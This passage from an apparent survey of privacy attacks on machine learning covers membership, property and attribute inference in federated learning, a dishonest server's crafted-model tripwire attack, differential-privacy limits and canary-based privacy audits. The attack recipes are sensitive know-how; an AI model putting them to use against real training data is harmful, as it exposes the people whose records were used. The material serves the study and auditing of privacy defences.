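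Zhu and colleagues tested FedMIA against client-level noise and other defences. Across the noise levels they tried, FedMIA scored better overall than the other attacks on a measure that combines leakage with the model's loss of accuracy. They gave the noise's standard deviation but no ε, so their results can't be compared with the limit for any budget. They note that secure aggregation would block FedMIA by hiding the individual updates, but that the computation and communication it requires make it hard to use in practice.

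### Local and central noise against the same attacks

Naseri and colleagues were the first to test differential privacy against Nasr and colleagues' white-box attacks in federated learning. They divided each of three datasets equally among four clients. They then looked for budgets that kept the model reasonably accurate, and attacked it at those budgets. They settled on a record-level ε of 8.6 for local noise and a client-level ε of 5.8 for central noise, both with δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

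| | No noise | Local noise, record-level ε = 8.6 | Central noise, client-level ε = 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 82% | 68% | 69% |
| Server watches | 84% | 58% | Not tested |
| Server alters the model | 91% | 53% | Not tested |
| Client watches | 73% | 52% | 58% |
| Client alters the model | 75% | 55% | 52% |

The server's attacks were not tested under central noise because that defence assumes an honest server. A dishonest server would see the same updates with or without the noise.

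The fall from 91% to 53% overstates the protection. Under local noise, the server's success rate was 58% when it only watched and 53% when it altered the model, which is supposed to be the stronger attack. A server that can alter the model can also choose only to watch, so its success rate should be at least 58%.

The active attack may have failed because it relies on detecting a sudden correction after gradient ascent, and noise in the client's training can hide one. Isolation may have made this worse, since an isolated client's noise builds up without the other clients' updates to average it out. An attacker who expected noise could make larger changes, repeat the test over several rounds or choose a new threshold using models trained with the same noise.

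This reversal did not occur on the other two datasets. Under local noise, the active server attack was right 62% of the time on shopping records, compared with 51% for watching. On hospital discharges, the figures were 59% and 55%. The paper gives no error ranges, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The property attack was much harder to stop. Naseri and colleagues trained a model to recognise gender in photographs of faces and tried to infer a racial characteristic of one client's photographs. With ten clients and central noise at a client-level ε of 8.1, the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%. (They call this score accuracy in their introduction but AUC in their description of the experiment.) The gender model was 83% accurate at that ε but only 57% accurate at ε = 4.7, which is too low to be useful.

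Local noise had failed too, as one would expect from a record-level guarantee. Central noise failed for a different reason. Its guarantee covers the whole client, so a small enough budget must limit what the attack can learn about that client's photographs. But at ε = 8.1 the guarantee was too weak to matter, because the general limit still allows an attacker to be right more than 99.9% of the time. Noise large enough to hide one of only ten clients also hides much of what the model has to learn, though the same noise would have far less effect on an average over thousands of phones.

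### Why the two budgets cannot be ranked

Whether central noise at ε = 5.8 was more private than local noise at ε = 8.6 depends on the attacker. Local noise was more private against the server, because central noise provides no protection there and its ε is effectively infinite. Central noise has the stronger guarantee against another client trying to learn something about a whole dataset. The local budget of 8.6 applies to single records, and for a client with 10,000 images it could mean a client-level budget as high as 86,000.

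Whether central or local noise better protects a single record from an attack by another client depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets. The client-level budget of 5.8 gives each record a budget of 5.8 under one definition and 11.6 under the other, and the budget of 8.6 lies between them. The attack results on CIFAR-100 were also mixed, with central noise giving better protection from a client that altered the model and local noise from one that only observed.

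Naseri and colleagues also warn against comparing record-level and client-level budgets directly. In theory one can convert a record-level budget into a client-level one, but the result is far too loose to be useful, so they compared the defences using attacks. Attack success rates measure both defences on the same scale, but the comparison holds only for the attack and observer tested.

### A dishonest server with a guaranteed success rate

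Most experiments show only whether a particular attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues proved a lower bound on the success rate a dishonest server can achieve under stated conditions. The attack requires one training round and one client's gradient, but no shadow models.

The server looks for a record T by sending the client a model whose first two layers act as a tripwire. For each input X, they compute

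z = max(τ − ‖X − T‖₁, 0)

where ‖X − T‖₁ is the sum of the differences between the two records' entries, ignoring signs. The server sets τ so low that z is above zero only if X is practically identical to T. One parameter of the model, a bias, has a non-zero gradient only when this happens. When the client returns its gradient, the server checks that one number. An earlier paper had introduced this attack and proved that it is always right when the data contain no noise.

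If the client adds noise to its records first, the attack can fail in two ways. The noise can move T too far from its original value to set off the tripwire, or it can move another record close enough to set it off by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues bounded the probability of each error. With n records, m possible noisy values for a record, and a probability P that noise moves a record out of its own neighbourhood,

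success rate ≥ 1 − ½ · (1 + n / (m − 1)) · P

Stronger noise raises P and lowers the guaranteed success rate, but it also distorts the data that the model has to learn from.

P depends on the type of noise. Nguyen and colleagues worked it out for generalised randomised response, which keeps a record's true value with probability e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1) and otherwise replaces it with a random other value. The attacker's advantage is then at least

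(e^ε − n) / (e^ε + m − 1)

For a client with 64 records and 1,000 possible values per record, this gives the following success rates, shown beside the general limit for the same ε.

| ε | Success the server is sure of | Limit for any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No better than guessing | 98.2% |
| 6 | 62% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 87% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.995% |

The lower bound is useful only once e^ε exceeds the number of records, which for 64 records means an ε above 4.2. It also weakens as the number of possible values grows. With a million values, the guaranteed success rate at ε = 8 is only 50.1%. The theorem therefore shows that large budgets can be unsafe. A bound near 50% does not show that a small budget is safe, because the actual attack may succeed much more often than the bound guarantees.

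The proof also assumes a powerful server, which already has the exact record, knows what the client's data generally look like, chooses the model's design and receives this client's gradient separately. The client has to train whatever model the server sends. The crafted first layer has a very regular pattern, so a client that inspected the model might notice it.

Nguyen and colleagues proved another bound for an attack on attention layers, the parts of a model that relate pieces of an input to one another. The server sets up two attention units, one of which excludes the target piece, so their outputs nearly match unless that piece is present. They assumed that the pieces of data are independent and sufficiently distinct, and that the noise is of limited size.

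In experiments, the tripwire attack approached 100% success on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ε approached 6. With one type of noise on CIFAR-10, keeping the attack's success rate below 80% reduced the model's accuracy by at least 20%. The attention attack on image models approached 100% success at ε = 3, although the general limit at that budget is 95.3%. This may be because the clients added noise separately to each patch of an image, so the budget applied to each patch rather than the whole image. The CIFAR-10 model divided every image into 49 patches, so a budget of 3 per patch could mean a budget of up to 147 for the whole image.

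The type of noise made a large difference even when the unit and the attack were the same. The next table shows the accuracy of the tripwire attack on BERT, a language model, averaged over text datasets. RAPPOR and dBitFlipPM randomise individual bits of the data.

| ε | Generalised randomised response | RAPPOR | dBitFlipPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 86% | 61% | 65% |
| 6 | 99% | 81% | 79% |
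| 8 | 100% | 98% | 96% |

These scores are consistent with the 53% to 58% that Naseri and colleagues' server achieved at ε = 8.6. Their clients added noise to gradients, which would defeat the tripwire attack in its present form because noise makes every gradient non-zero, whether or not the record is present. The server would have to judge whether the gradient was larger than noise alone would make it, and clipping limits the gradient's size.

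DP-SGD also keeps its guarantee when the server sends a malicious model, since the client clips and adds noise the same way whatever model it receives. If the Gaussian curve describes Naseri and colleagues' noise well, no server could be right about a record more than about 81% of the time at ε = 8.6 and δ = 10⁻⁵. That limit is far above the 58% their attack reached, so a better attack might recover much more.

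## Attribute inference: separating leakage from good guessing

In attribute inference, the attacker usually assumes that a person's record is in the training data and guesses a field missing from the attacker's copy. The attacker may guess correctly most of the time from general knowledge about people, so a high success rate may have little to do with the model.

### The basic attack

Suppose the insurer has everything in a patient's record except the genetic variant, and knows that the hospital readmitted the patient. The basic attack has three steps.

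1. The insurer makes one copy of the record for each possible value of the missing field, here one with the variant and one without.
2. The insurer runs each copy through the model and notes the probability it gives to readmission, the patient's real outcome.
3. The insurer picks the value that gave the higher probability.

If the model gives readmission a probability of 0.80 with the variant and 0.55 without it, the insurer guesses that the patient carries the variant. The attack can work because training raises the probability of the real outcome for the patient's complete, correct record. But it can also work because the variant makes readmission more likely in general, in which case it would work just as well on a patient who was never in the data.

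Versions of the attack differ mainly in how they use general statistics. Yeom and colleagues ran a membership attack on each copy and, among the copies that passed as members, kept the one with the most common value. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, dropped the membership test and used the model's probability directly. They also tried multiplying it by an estimate of how likely each value is, given the rest of the record. If only 30% of similar patients carry the variant, the two products are 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 and 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so the guess changes to "no variant".

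### Two corrections to raw accuracy

Suppose 70% of patients carry the variant. An insurer who always answers "carrier" is then right 70% of the time, while an attack on the model is right 78% of the time. If guessing from public statistics on age, sex and blood results is right 76% of the time, the model has added only two percentage points.

An attacker can guess a person's attributes from general statistics alone. Statisticians call this imputation and have long used it to fill gaps in survey data. The first correction is to subtract the imputation baseline, the accuracy an attacker could reach this way, from the attack's accuracy. The second is to run the same attack on people who were not in the training data. Yeom and colleagues defined the attribute advantage as the attack's accuracy on members minus its accuracy on non-members.

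If members and non-members come from the same population, the two corrections fit together:

attack on members − imputation = (attack on members − attack on non-members) + (attack on non-members − imputation)

If the attack is right about 77% of non-members, the 2-point difference splits into two parts of 1 point each. The first is the attribute advantage, which exists only because these patients' own records were in the data. The second comes from general knowledge that the insurer gained from the model, which would also expose a patient who refused to take part.

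### Attacks that lost to imputation

Jayaraman and Evans compared several attacks to imputation on two large datasets they had assembled. Texas-100X has 925,128 hospital records, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has about 1.7 million US census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. They trained each model on 50,000 records and used a neural network for the imputation. The table shows the share of correct guesses. The attack by Mehnaz and colleagues chooses between values by checking which ones lead the model to predict the right outcome, and how confidently.

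| Method | Census19, gender | Census19, race | Texas-100X, gender | Texas-100X, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Mehnaz and colleagues | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Model's probability alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Model's probability × imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

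The three attacks that did not use imputation were less accurate on race and ethnicity than always guessing the most common value. Two of them were right about race only 6% of the time because they ignored how rare some values are. Only the attack that included imputation beat imputation alone in every column.

Jayaraman and Evans conclude that these attacks reveal essentially nothing that imputation would not. Their conclusion is slightly too strong for gender in Census19, where the combined attack beat imputation by five points and the results varied by less than one point between runs. That gain could still come from general knowledge that the model learned from its 50,000 training records.

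### What white-box access added

Average accuracy counts a correct guess the same for every value of a trait, although the rare value is often the sensitive one. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had the attacker pick the 100 people most likely to have a particular minority value from 10,000 training records. They scored the attack by precision, the share of those 100 who have that value. Random picks would score 28% for Hispanic patients in Texas-100X and 6% for Asian people in Census19.

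They also designed a white-box attack, which looks at the model's neurons, the small units inside a neural network. The attacker needs a sample of records for which the trait is known. To look for Hispanic patients, the attacker changes the ethnicity field of every non-Hispanic patient in the sample to "Hispanic" and runs all the sample records through the model. Some neurons respond more strongly to patients who really are Hispanic than to those whose field was changed. The attacker picks the ten neurons most closely linked to the true value and ranks the target records by the weighted average of those neurons' responses.

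The attacker's sample also served to train the imputation, so both methods started from the same outside knowledge.

| Precision among the top 100 | 5,000 known records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X, imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Texas-100X, black-box with imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Texas-100X, white-box alone | 49% | 52% | 47% |
| Census19, imputation | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Census19, black-box with imputation | 89% | 27% | 60% |
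| Census19, white-box alone | 85% | 82% | 67% |

An attacker who knew 5,000 records gained little or nothing from the model. With only 50 or 500 known records, the white-box attack found many more people than imputation did. The largest gap was in Census19 with 500 records, where the white-box attack reached 82% and imputation reached 25%. This gap is partly an artefact, because imputation reached 55% with 50 records, and an attacker with 500 could have used only 50 of them. Measured against that 55%, the gain is 27 points instead of 57.

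The white-box attack mostly exploited general patterns. In Texas-100X, with 5,000 known records, it strongly flagged about 76 patients per run whom imputation had rated unlikely to be Hispanic, and an average of 39 of them were Hispanic. Jayaraman and Evans removed these Hispanic patients from the training data and retrained the model. The attack still exposed about 23 of them, and it exposed about 11 others for the first time.

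Some researchers regard this kind of inference as ordinary science, since it doesn't depend on the patient's own record. Jayaraman and Evans agree that releasing a model adds no risk when the statistics are public anyway. But if only the hospitals have enough data to learn a pattern, their model lets the insurer make inferences it could not make before. A patient cannot prevent this by staying out of the study, so the hospitals would have to restrict access to the model or limit what it reveals about the population.

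### Realistic attackers and exposed groups

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) object to judging attribute attacks by comparison with imputation. Mehnaz had co-designed one of the attacks that did worse than imputation. The paper argues that real attackers seldom have good data for imputation, and that an average over everyone hides groups on whom the attack works well.

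On the first objection, they distinguish "ideal" imputation, trained on data with the same distribution as the target's training data, from "practical" imputation, trained on data with a different distribution. In Adult, an older census dataset, 52% of the training records had the trait in question. When only 10% or 20% of the attacker's own records had it, imputation did worse than the attacks on the model, which were right about 70% of the time and needed no outside records.

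The second objection rests on the correlation between the trait and the outcome the model predicts. Where marriage and high income are strongly correlated, a model trained to predict income also reveals a lot about marital status. The attacker can compare groups without knowing anyone's marital status by running each record through the model twice, once as married and once as single. In a group with a strong correlation, switching the status shifts the model's confidence a lot, and in opposite directions for high and low earners. Kabir and colleagues use this pattern to score each group and attack only the highest-scoring groups.

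The next table shows the accuracy of the attack by Mehnaz and colleagues on the Adult dataset, first for all records and then for about a tenth of them.

| | Everyone | Top tenth, chosen by occupation | Top tenth, chosen by four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the model | 70.0% | 81.6% | 86.7% |
| Ideal imputation | 74.5% | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| Practical imputation | 65.1% | 65.2% | 68.7% |

The attack clearly beats practical imputation, but how weak that baseline is depends on the data the evaluator chooses. If 10% of the attacker's sample has the trait when the real rate is 52%, the attacker could often correct the error with one published statistic. The attack does worse than ideal imputation when scored on everyone, and equally well on the tenth of people chosen by occupation.

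The nine-point lead in the last column is the best evidence for the reply, because Adult is a natural dataset. In Census19 and Texas-100X, Kabir and colleagues sampled the records so that the link between trait and outcome differed between groups. They set it to zero in one state and made it steadily stronger across the other 50. Those experiments show that an attacker can find exposed groups, but not how often such groups occur.

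Even on Adult, each method chose its own target group, so 86.7% and 77.9% may describe different people. A fair baseline would be imputation on the group the attack selected. In Texas-100X, the attack correctly inferred the sex of every patient in the most exposed 1%. The groups depended partly on the diagnosis at admission. Some diagnoses occur in only one sex, so a guess from the diagnosis alone might do as well.

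The reply is therefore right on one point, that practical imputation is the right baseline for measuring a particular attacker's gain, which is the difference between what that attacker can guess with and without the model. Ideal imputation is the stricter test of whether the model reveals more than the population's general patterns. Kabir and colleagues themselves recommend practical imputation as a baseline and ideal imputation as a benchmark. Neither comparison involves non-members, so neither measures what a person risks by contributing a record.

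### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy limits only the part of the leak that depends on the person's own record. Let D₁ be the hospitals' data if the patient carries the variant, and D₀ the same data if the patient does not. If the budget covers replacing one record with another, D₁ and D₀ are neighbours. With δ = 0, training is then at most e^ε times as likely to produce any given model from D₁ as from D₀. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the insurer's odds by exactly this ratio of probabilities, so

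odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε · odds before

An insurer who starts out 70% sure has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. At ε = 1, the model can raise those odds to at most 6.34, a probability of 86%.

If the budget is instead defined for adding or removing one record, changing the variant counts as two steps, a removal and an addition, so the factor may be as large as e^(2ε). The insurer could then become 94.5% sure at the same reported ε.

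| Belief before | ε = 1, replacing a record | ε = 1, adding or removing | ε = 3, replacing a record | ε = 3, adding or removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 86% | 94.5% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

With δ above zero, a few rare outputs can exceed these limits.

The 86% is the most confident the insurer can be after one output, whereas an attack success rate averages over all outputs, including those that leave the insurer less sure. Suppose the hospitals use randomised response at ε = 1 to report whether the patient carries the variant, so the answer is true 73.1% of the time. The answer is "yes" in 59% of cases, and the insurer is then 86% sure that the patient is a carrier. In the other 41% the answer is "no", and the insurer is only 54% sure that the patient is not a carrier. On average the insurer is right 73.1% of the time, three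 percentage points better than if it always guessed "carrier".

If the insurer starts out more than 73.1% sure, a budget of 1 rules out any gain in accuracy from the patient's own record, because the original guess remains more likely whatever the output. Gaussian noise protects more than this limit requires. In the earlier example of a published carrier count, a standard deviation of 4.22 gives ε = 1. An insurer who is 70% sure would then change the guess only if the published number fell about 15 below the count of the other carriers. This happens in fewer than three of every 10,000 releases, so accuracy stays at 70.0%.

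A more general limit comes from Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. They assume an attacker who knows every other record and has some prior belief about the last one. If f is the trade-off curve of the training procedure, then

attack success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

where the baseline is the success rate of the best guess without the model. The same formula covers guessing a trait, reconstructing a whole record and singling out a person. For a trait with 20 equally common values, the baseline is 5%, and at ε = 1 the limit is 13.6%. For a two-valued trait with a baseline of 70%, the formula gives 89%, which is much looser than it needs to be. Kulynych and colleagues prove a tighter limit for traits with two values when the budget covers replacing a record, and at ε = 1 it is the 73.1%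 of randomised response.

Kulynych and colleagues applied their method to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard conversion from ε, an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline, while the trade-off curve limits the gain to 52. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they estimate a possible gain of less than 0.001 points. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because guessing "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Under the odds limit at ε = 10.6, an attacker's suspicion that someone has the disease could still rise from 0.01% to about 80%. They warn that a developer could make a release look safe by choosing an unrealistic baseline.

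All these limits assume the insurer already has general knowledge about patients. In the derivation, D₁ and D₀ agree on every other patient, so the insurer's starting belief already reflects any patterns in those patients' data that apply to people like this one. A real insurer knows less and can learn these patterns from the model. If the model shows that nearly everyone with a certain blood pattern carries the variant, the insurer's belief may rise from 50% to 90% even at ε = 0.1, without violating the guarantee.

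Jayaraman and Evans retrained their models with differential privacy (ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵). With 50 known records, the white-box attack's precision fell from 47% to 46% on Texas-100X. On Census19 it rose from 67% to 76%, apparently because the noise strengthened the link between some neurons and the trait. The attack was about as precise on non-members as on members, at 48% and 49% on Texas-100X with 5,000 known records. The attribute advantage was therefore about one point, although access to the model gained an attacker with 50 known records 22 points over imputation. Earlier theoretical work concluded that private models resist attribute inference, but it measured success by the attribute advantage, which leaves out most of that gain.

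### Guessing a client's trait in federated learning

Some federated attacks try to infer a trait of a whole client instead of a field in one record. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, tried to infer a speaker's gender from the updates the speaker's device sends while helping to train an emotion-recognition model. Their attacker knows none of the speaker's data, so the attack is closer to property inference. When each device has one owner, though, a trait of the client is also a trait of a person.

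The researchers used three sets of recordings by actors. One set served as the private clients' data, and the attacker used the other two to simulate federated training. The speakers' genders were known in the simulation, so the attacker could use the resulting updates to train a network to predict gender. The attack success rate was the share of correct guesses on ten random updates from each client, averaged over clients.

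Without noise, the attack's success rate ranged from 70% to 97%, depending on the recordings, the speech features and the training method. The three sets had equal or nearly equal numbers of men and women, so the baseline is close to 50% and most of the score is real leakage. But the highest scores rest on very few people, because two of the sets had only 10 and 12 speakers, and Feng and colleagues split each speaker's recordings among ten clients. Nearly all the information came from the first layer. Attacks that used only updates to the last layer scored between 50% and 65%.

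They then trained with noise at budgets of ε = 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. An attacker with one update did much worse even at ε = 1,000 and failed at ε = 10 or below, but emotion recognition also became substantially worse at those strict budgets. At ε = 1,000, an attacker who combined updates from several rounds could infer gender again.

The formal guarantee explains little of this protection, because it covers one recording, whereas a speaker's gender affects all of that speaker's recordings. The experiments also set δ to 0.1, which would permit a method that published each recording with a probability of 10%. The noise stopped this attack at budgets where the formal limit rules out almost nothing, so a better attack might still succeed. A companion study, *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition* (Feng, Peri and Narayanan, 2022), used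 a client-level guarantee, which is the right unit for a client's trait. When the attacker saw a single update, this too reduced the leak while keeping the model useful. Client-level noise can still fail at a weak budget, as Naseri and colleagues' property attack showed.

### Guessing a trait in each record

In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024) attacked models that predict a number, such as a person's income or medical charges, to infer one unknown field in a client's individual records. Their attacker knows every other field, including the number to be predicted, and sees the messages between the client and the server.

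Earlier federated attacks searched for the trait values whose gradients best match the client's update. Because an update mixes the effects of all the client's records, these attacks weaken as the client's dataset grows. In one regression test, accuracy fell to that of guessing once the client held more than 256 records. Diana and colleagues instead estimate the model that the client would get by training only on its data, and then run the basic attack on that model.

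They proved a guarantee for linear models with a two-valued trait. If E is the model's mean squared error on the client's records and θ is the amount that the trait adds to the prediction,

accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E / θ²

The attacker gets a record wrong only if the model's prediction is off by at least θ/2, and the mean squared error E limits how many records can be that far off. Suppose smoking adds $20,000 to predicted medical charges and the root-mean-square error is $5,000, so E is 25 million. The attacker then infers smoking status correctly for at least 75% of the client's records. Overfitting to the client's data lowers E, which raises the attacker's guaranteed accuracy.

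A passive attacker uses the last model the client returned. An active attacker, such as a dishonest server, sends the client adjusted versions of the client's own model for 50 extra rounds, so that the model fits the client's records more and more closely. The table shows the share of correct guesses for neural networks.

| | Louisiana incomes, 10 clients: gender | US incomes, 51 clients: gender | Medical charges, 2 clients: smoking |
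|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier gradient attack, passive | 60% | 55% | 87% |
| New attack, passive | 75% | 56% | 96% |
| New attack, active | 94% | 78% | 97% |

The paper mainly compares its attack with other attacks, so it remains unclear how much of the attack's success comes from imputation. About 80% of the people in the medical dataset do not smoke, and smokers' charges are much higher, so an attacker who knows the charges could guess who smokes without any model. For the Louisiana data, Diana and colleagues divided the records among clients in a way that strengthened the link between gender and income within each client, and all the attacks improved as the link grew stronger.

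The rise from 75% to 94% in Louisiana comes from the model, because the attacker's outside knowledge stayed the same. It could reflect memorised records or a pattern peculiar to that client. Running the attack on the 10% of records that each client set aside for validation would distinguish between these explanations.

In preliminary tests on classification, their attack did worse than the gradient attack, and their explanation shows how easily an attack turns into imputation. If the model always rates a man as more likely to be rich than a woman whose other data are the same, the attack labels every rich person a man and everyone else a woman, using nothing about the individual except income.

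Diana and colleagues also trained with a federated version of DP-SGD that protects single records, the right unit for this attack. Their attack still beat earlier ones in most settings, but that ranking does not show how much the noise protected anyone, since every attack may have fallen towards the imputation baseline.

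## What attack results can prove about a privacy guarantee

An attack can disprove a claimed privacy budget but cannot confirm one. If training satisfies ε = 1, that budget limits how well any attack can do, so an attack that exceeds the limit in a sound test shows that the claim is wrong. An attack that stays within the limit shows only that this attacker failed. As Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) explain in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, a mathematical proof gives an upper bound on the true ε, and a privacy audit, which converts an attack's error rates into a value of ε, gives a lower bound. If the audit's bound is higher than the proof's, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

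Such mistakes do occur. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a flawed proof for a standard building block called the sparse vector technique, rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and careless handling of the seed that determines a program's random noise.

### From error rates to epsilon

The inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which follows from the definition of differential privacy, can be solved for ε:

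ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Its mirror image gives a second bound:

ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR))

Both lower bounds hold, so the evaluator can use the larger one. Suppose an attack on the six hospitals' model has a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, and δ is negligible. Both then equal ln(55/45), so ε is at least 0.2. This result is compatible with a claimed budget of either 1 or 10.

The evaluator estimates the FPR and TPR from a limited number of trials, so both need confidence limits, usually calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly. The upper limit for the FPR is the highest true rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing as few false positives as were observed. The lower limit for the TPR is the lowest true rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing as many true positives as were observed. The evaluator puts these two pessimistic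 values into the formula.

Suppose an attack makes no mistakes in 100 trials with the patient's record and 100 without it. The upper limit p on the FPR satisfies (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p is 2.95%. The lower limit on the TPR is 97.05%, and the lower bound on ε is ln(97.05/2.95), or about 3.5. These 200 trials cannot prove a higher bound, even if the model provides no privacy at all.

| Trials of each kind | ε proved by TPR 55%, FPR 45% | ε proved by a perfect attack |
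|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 8.1 |

Even a perfect attack needs about 66,000 trials of each kind to prove that ε is at least 10.

Each limit in the table has 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one of the two is wrong could reach 10%. Keeping the overall chance to 5% lowers the result from 3.5 to 3.3. Steinke and colleagues stress that the confidence level describes the audit procedure, not how likely the claimed budget is to be true. An evaluator who runs twenty audits and reports only the highest bound should expect some false alarms. Choosing the attack's threshold on the same trials that supply the error rates also makes false alarms more likely.

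Even the best possible attack can give a low bound on ε. In the earlier example of a published count with Gaussian noise, the most accurate attack has a TPR of about 55% and an FPR of about 45%, so the formula gives a bound of 0.2, although the true ε is 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. A stricter threshold would raise the ratio of TPR to FPR, but outputs that give strong evidence are very rare.

An evaluator who knows that the noise is Gaussian can avoid this problem by estimating the distance between the two bell curves:

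μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Here μ is 0.25, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1, slightly above 1 because the rates were rounded. But this conversion is wrong if the noise isn't Gaussian. For example, randomised response at ε = 1 lets an attacker guess correctly 73.1% of the time, which the Gaussian formula would convert to an ε of about 5.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### Many runs with one canary

The basic audit, which *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out as an algorithm, tests one canary in many separate training runs.

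1. The evaluator chooses a dataset and a canary.
2. Before each run, the evaluator flips a coin to decide whether to include the canary, then trains a model.
3. The attacker scores each model, and a threshold turns the scores into guesses.
4. The evaluator counts the errors, calculates confidence limits and converts them into a bound on ε.

Every run is an independent trial, as the Clopper–Pearson method requires. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows that with the right datasets and attack, and enough runs, this bound approaches the true ε for any algorithm. But according to Negoescu and colleagues, evaluators need thousands of runs with Clopper–Pearson limits, or about 500 with Bayesian statistics. At six minutes per model, 2,000 runs on CIFAR-10 would take more than eight days, and a federated model can take weeks to train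 once.

Negoescu and colleagues propose Epsilon*, a measure that takes less computation because it needs no retraining. It compares a finished model's losses on its training records with its losses on other records from the same population, and puts the resulting error rates into formulas like those above. Epsilon* measures how much one model leaks, while differential privacy limits the whole training procedure, so a model could have a low Epsilon* even if its training procedure occasionally produces very leaky models.

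### One run with many canaries

An evaluator can also insert many canaries into one training run, but the guesses about them are not independent because the same noise affects them all. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes an auditing toolkit, notes that this breaks an assumption behind ordinary confidence intervals. One of the toolkit's methods reports the highest upper end among such intervals as the "empirical epsilon". That figure may be a useful warning, but it is not a lower bound, so it cannot disprove a claimed budget.

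Steinke and colleagues found a valid way to use a single run.

1. The evaluator prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The evaluator trains one model on the included canaries, usually together with ordinary data.
3. The attacker scores every canary. With black-box access, the score is how much the loss on the canary fell during training. With white-box access, it measures how far the training steps moved the model in the direction that the canary would push it.
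4. The attacker guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The evaluator finds the largest ε that would make so many correct guesses improbable.

Step 5 relies on a theorem that, if δ is zero, the attacker is no more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That probability is the success rate against randomised response, which is again the worst case. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the lower limit on the success rate is 83.6%, so ε is at least 1.6. If all 100 are right, ε is at least 3.5, the same bound as from 200 separate training runs.

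A δ above zero raises the chance of a false alarm by up to 2mδ, where m is the number of canaries. With 1,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, the increase is at most two percentage points. When Xiang and colleagues tested the method with δ = 0.01, it could not prove anything with more than 100 canaries.

Steinke and colleagues used their audit on a CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 4. With white-box access, they showed that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

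Adding more canaries cannot always close this gap. Keinan and colleagues give three reasons, illustrating each with an algorithm that has no finite ε. One is a "name and shame" algorithm, which exposes a single record. An auditor who must guess about many canaries learns nothing about the others. Another algorithm publishes the entire dataset 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. Because the auditor runs it only once, the best attack is right 50.5% of the time on average.

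The third reason is interference between canaries. Suppose an algorithm reports only whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who may know every entry but one, and who could then work out the last entry exactly. A one-run auditor has to guess all the entries at once, and if there are more than two, it can do no better than chance. Keinan and colleagues found that interference is a particular problem in audits of DP-SGD, where every canary contributes to the same model.

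Better canaries raise the bound mainly at large budgets. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), specially designed canaries gave clearly higher bounds than random or mislabelled images at ε = 10, but at ε = 1 every kind gave a bound close to zero, and the results varied widely between runs.

### Tighter one-run audits

Some of the shortfall comes from the statistics. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the original one-run audit falls short even for simple Gaussian noise. The audit compares the attacker's guesses with the worst case for a given ε, but most guesses are much less accurate than that under Gaussian noise at the same ε.

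Xiang and colleagues instead test a whole trade-off curve. The evaluator supposes that training satisfies a certain curve, calculates how many mistakes the best attacker would make, and rejects the curve if the real attacker made improbably few. The calculation accounts for the attacker choosing which guesses to make, since the 1,000 most confident guesses out of 100,000 should be more accurate than 1,000 chosen at random. The curve determines how much more accurate. For Gaussian noise, the resulting lower bound on ε reached the true value once there were enough canaries. On DP-SGD, it was higher than the bounds from earlier methods.

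In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) use canaries' scores directly, because converting them into guesses discards information. They add up each canary's signal over all of training, then fit one bell curve to the included canaries' scores and another to the excluded canaries' scores. The bound is the lowest ε given by any pair of curves compatible with the scores. On a CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 8, the bound was about 6.7, compared with 4.7 from an earlier method based on trade-off curves and 3.3 from the method of Steinke and colleagues.

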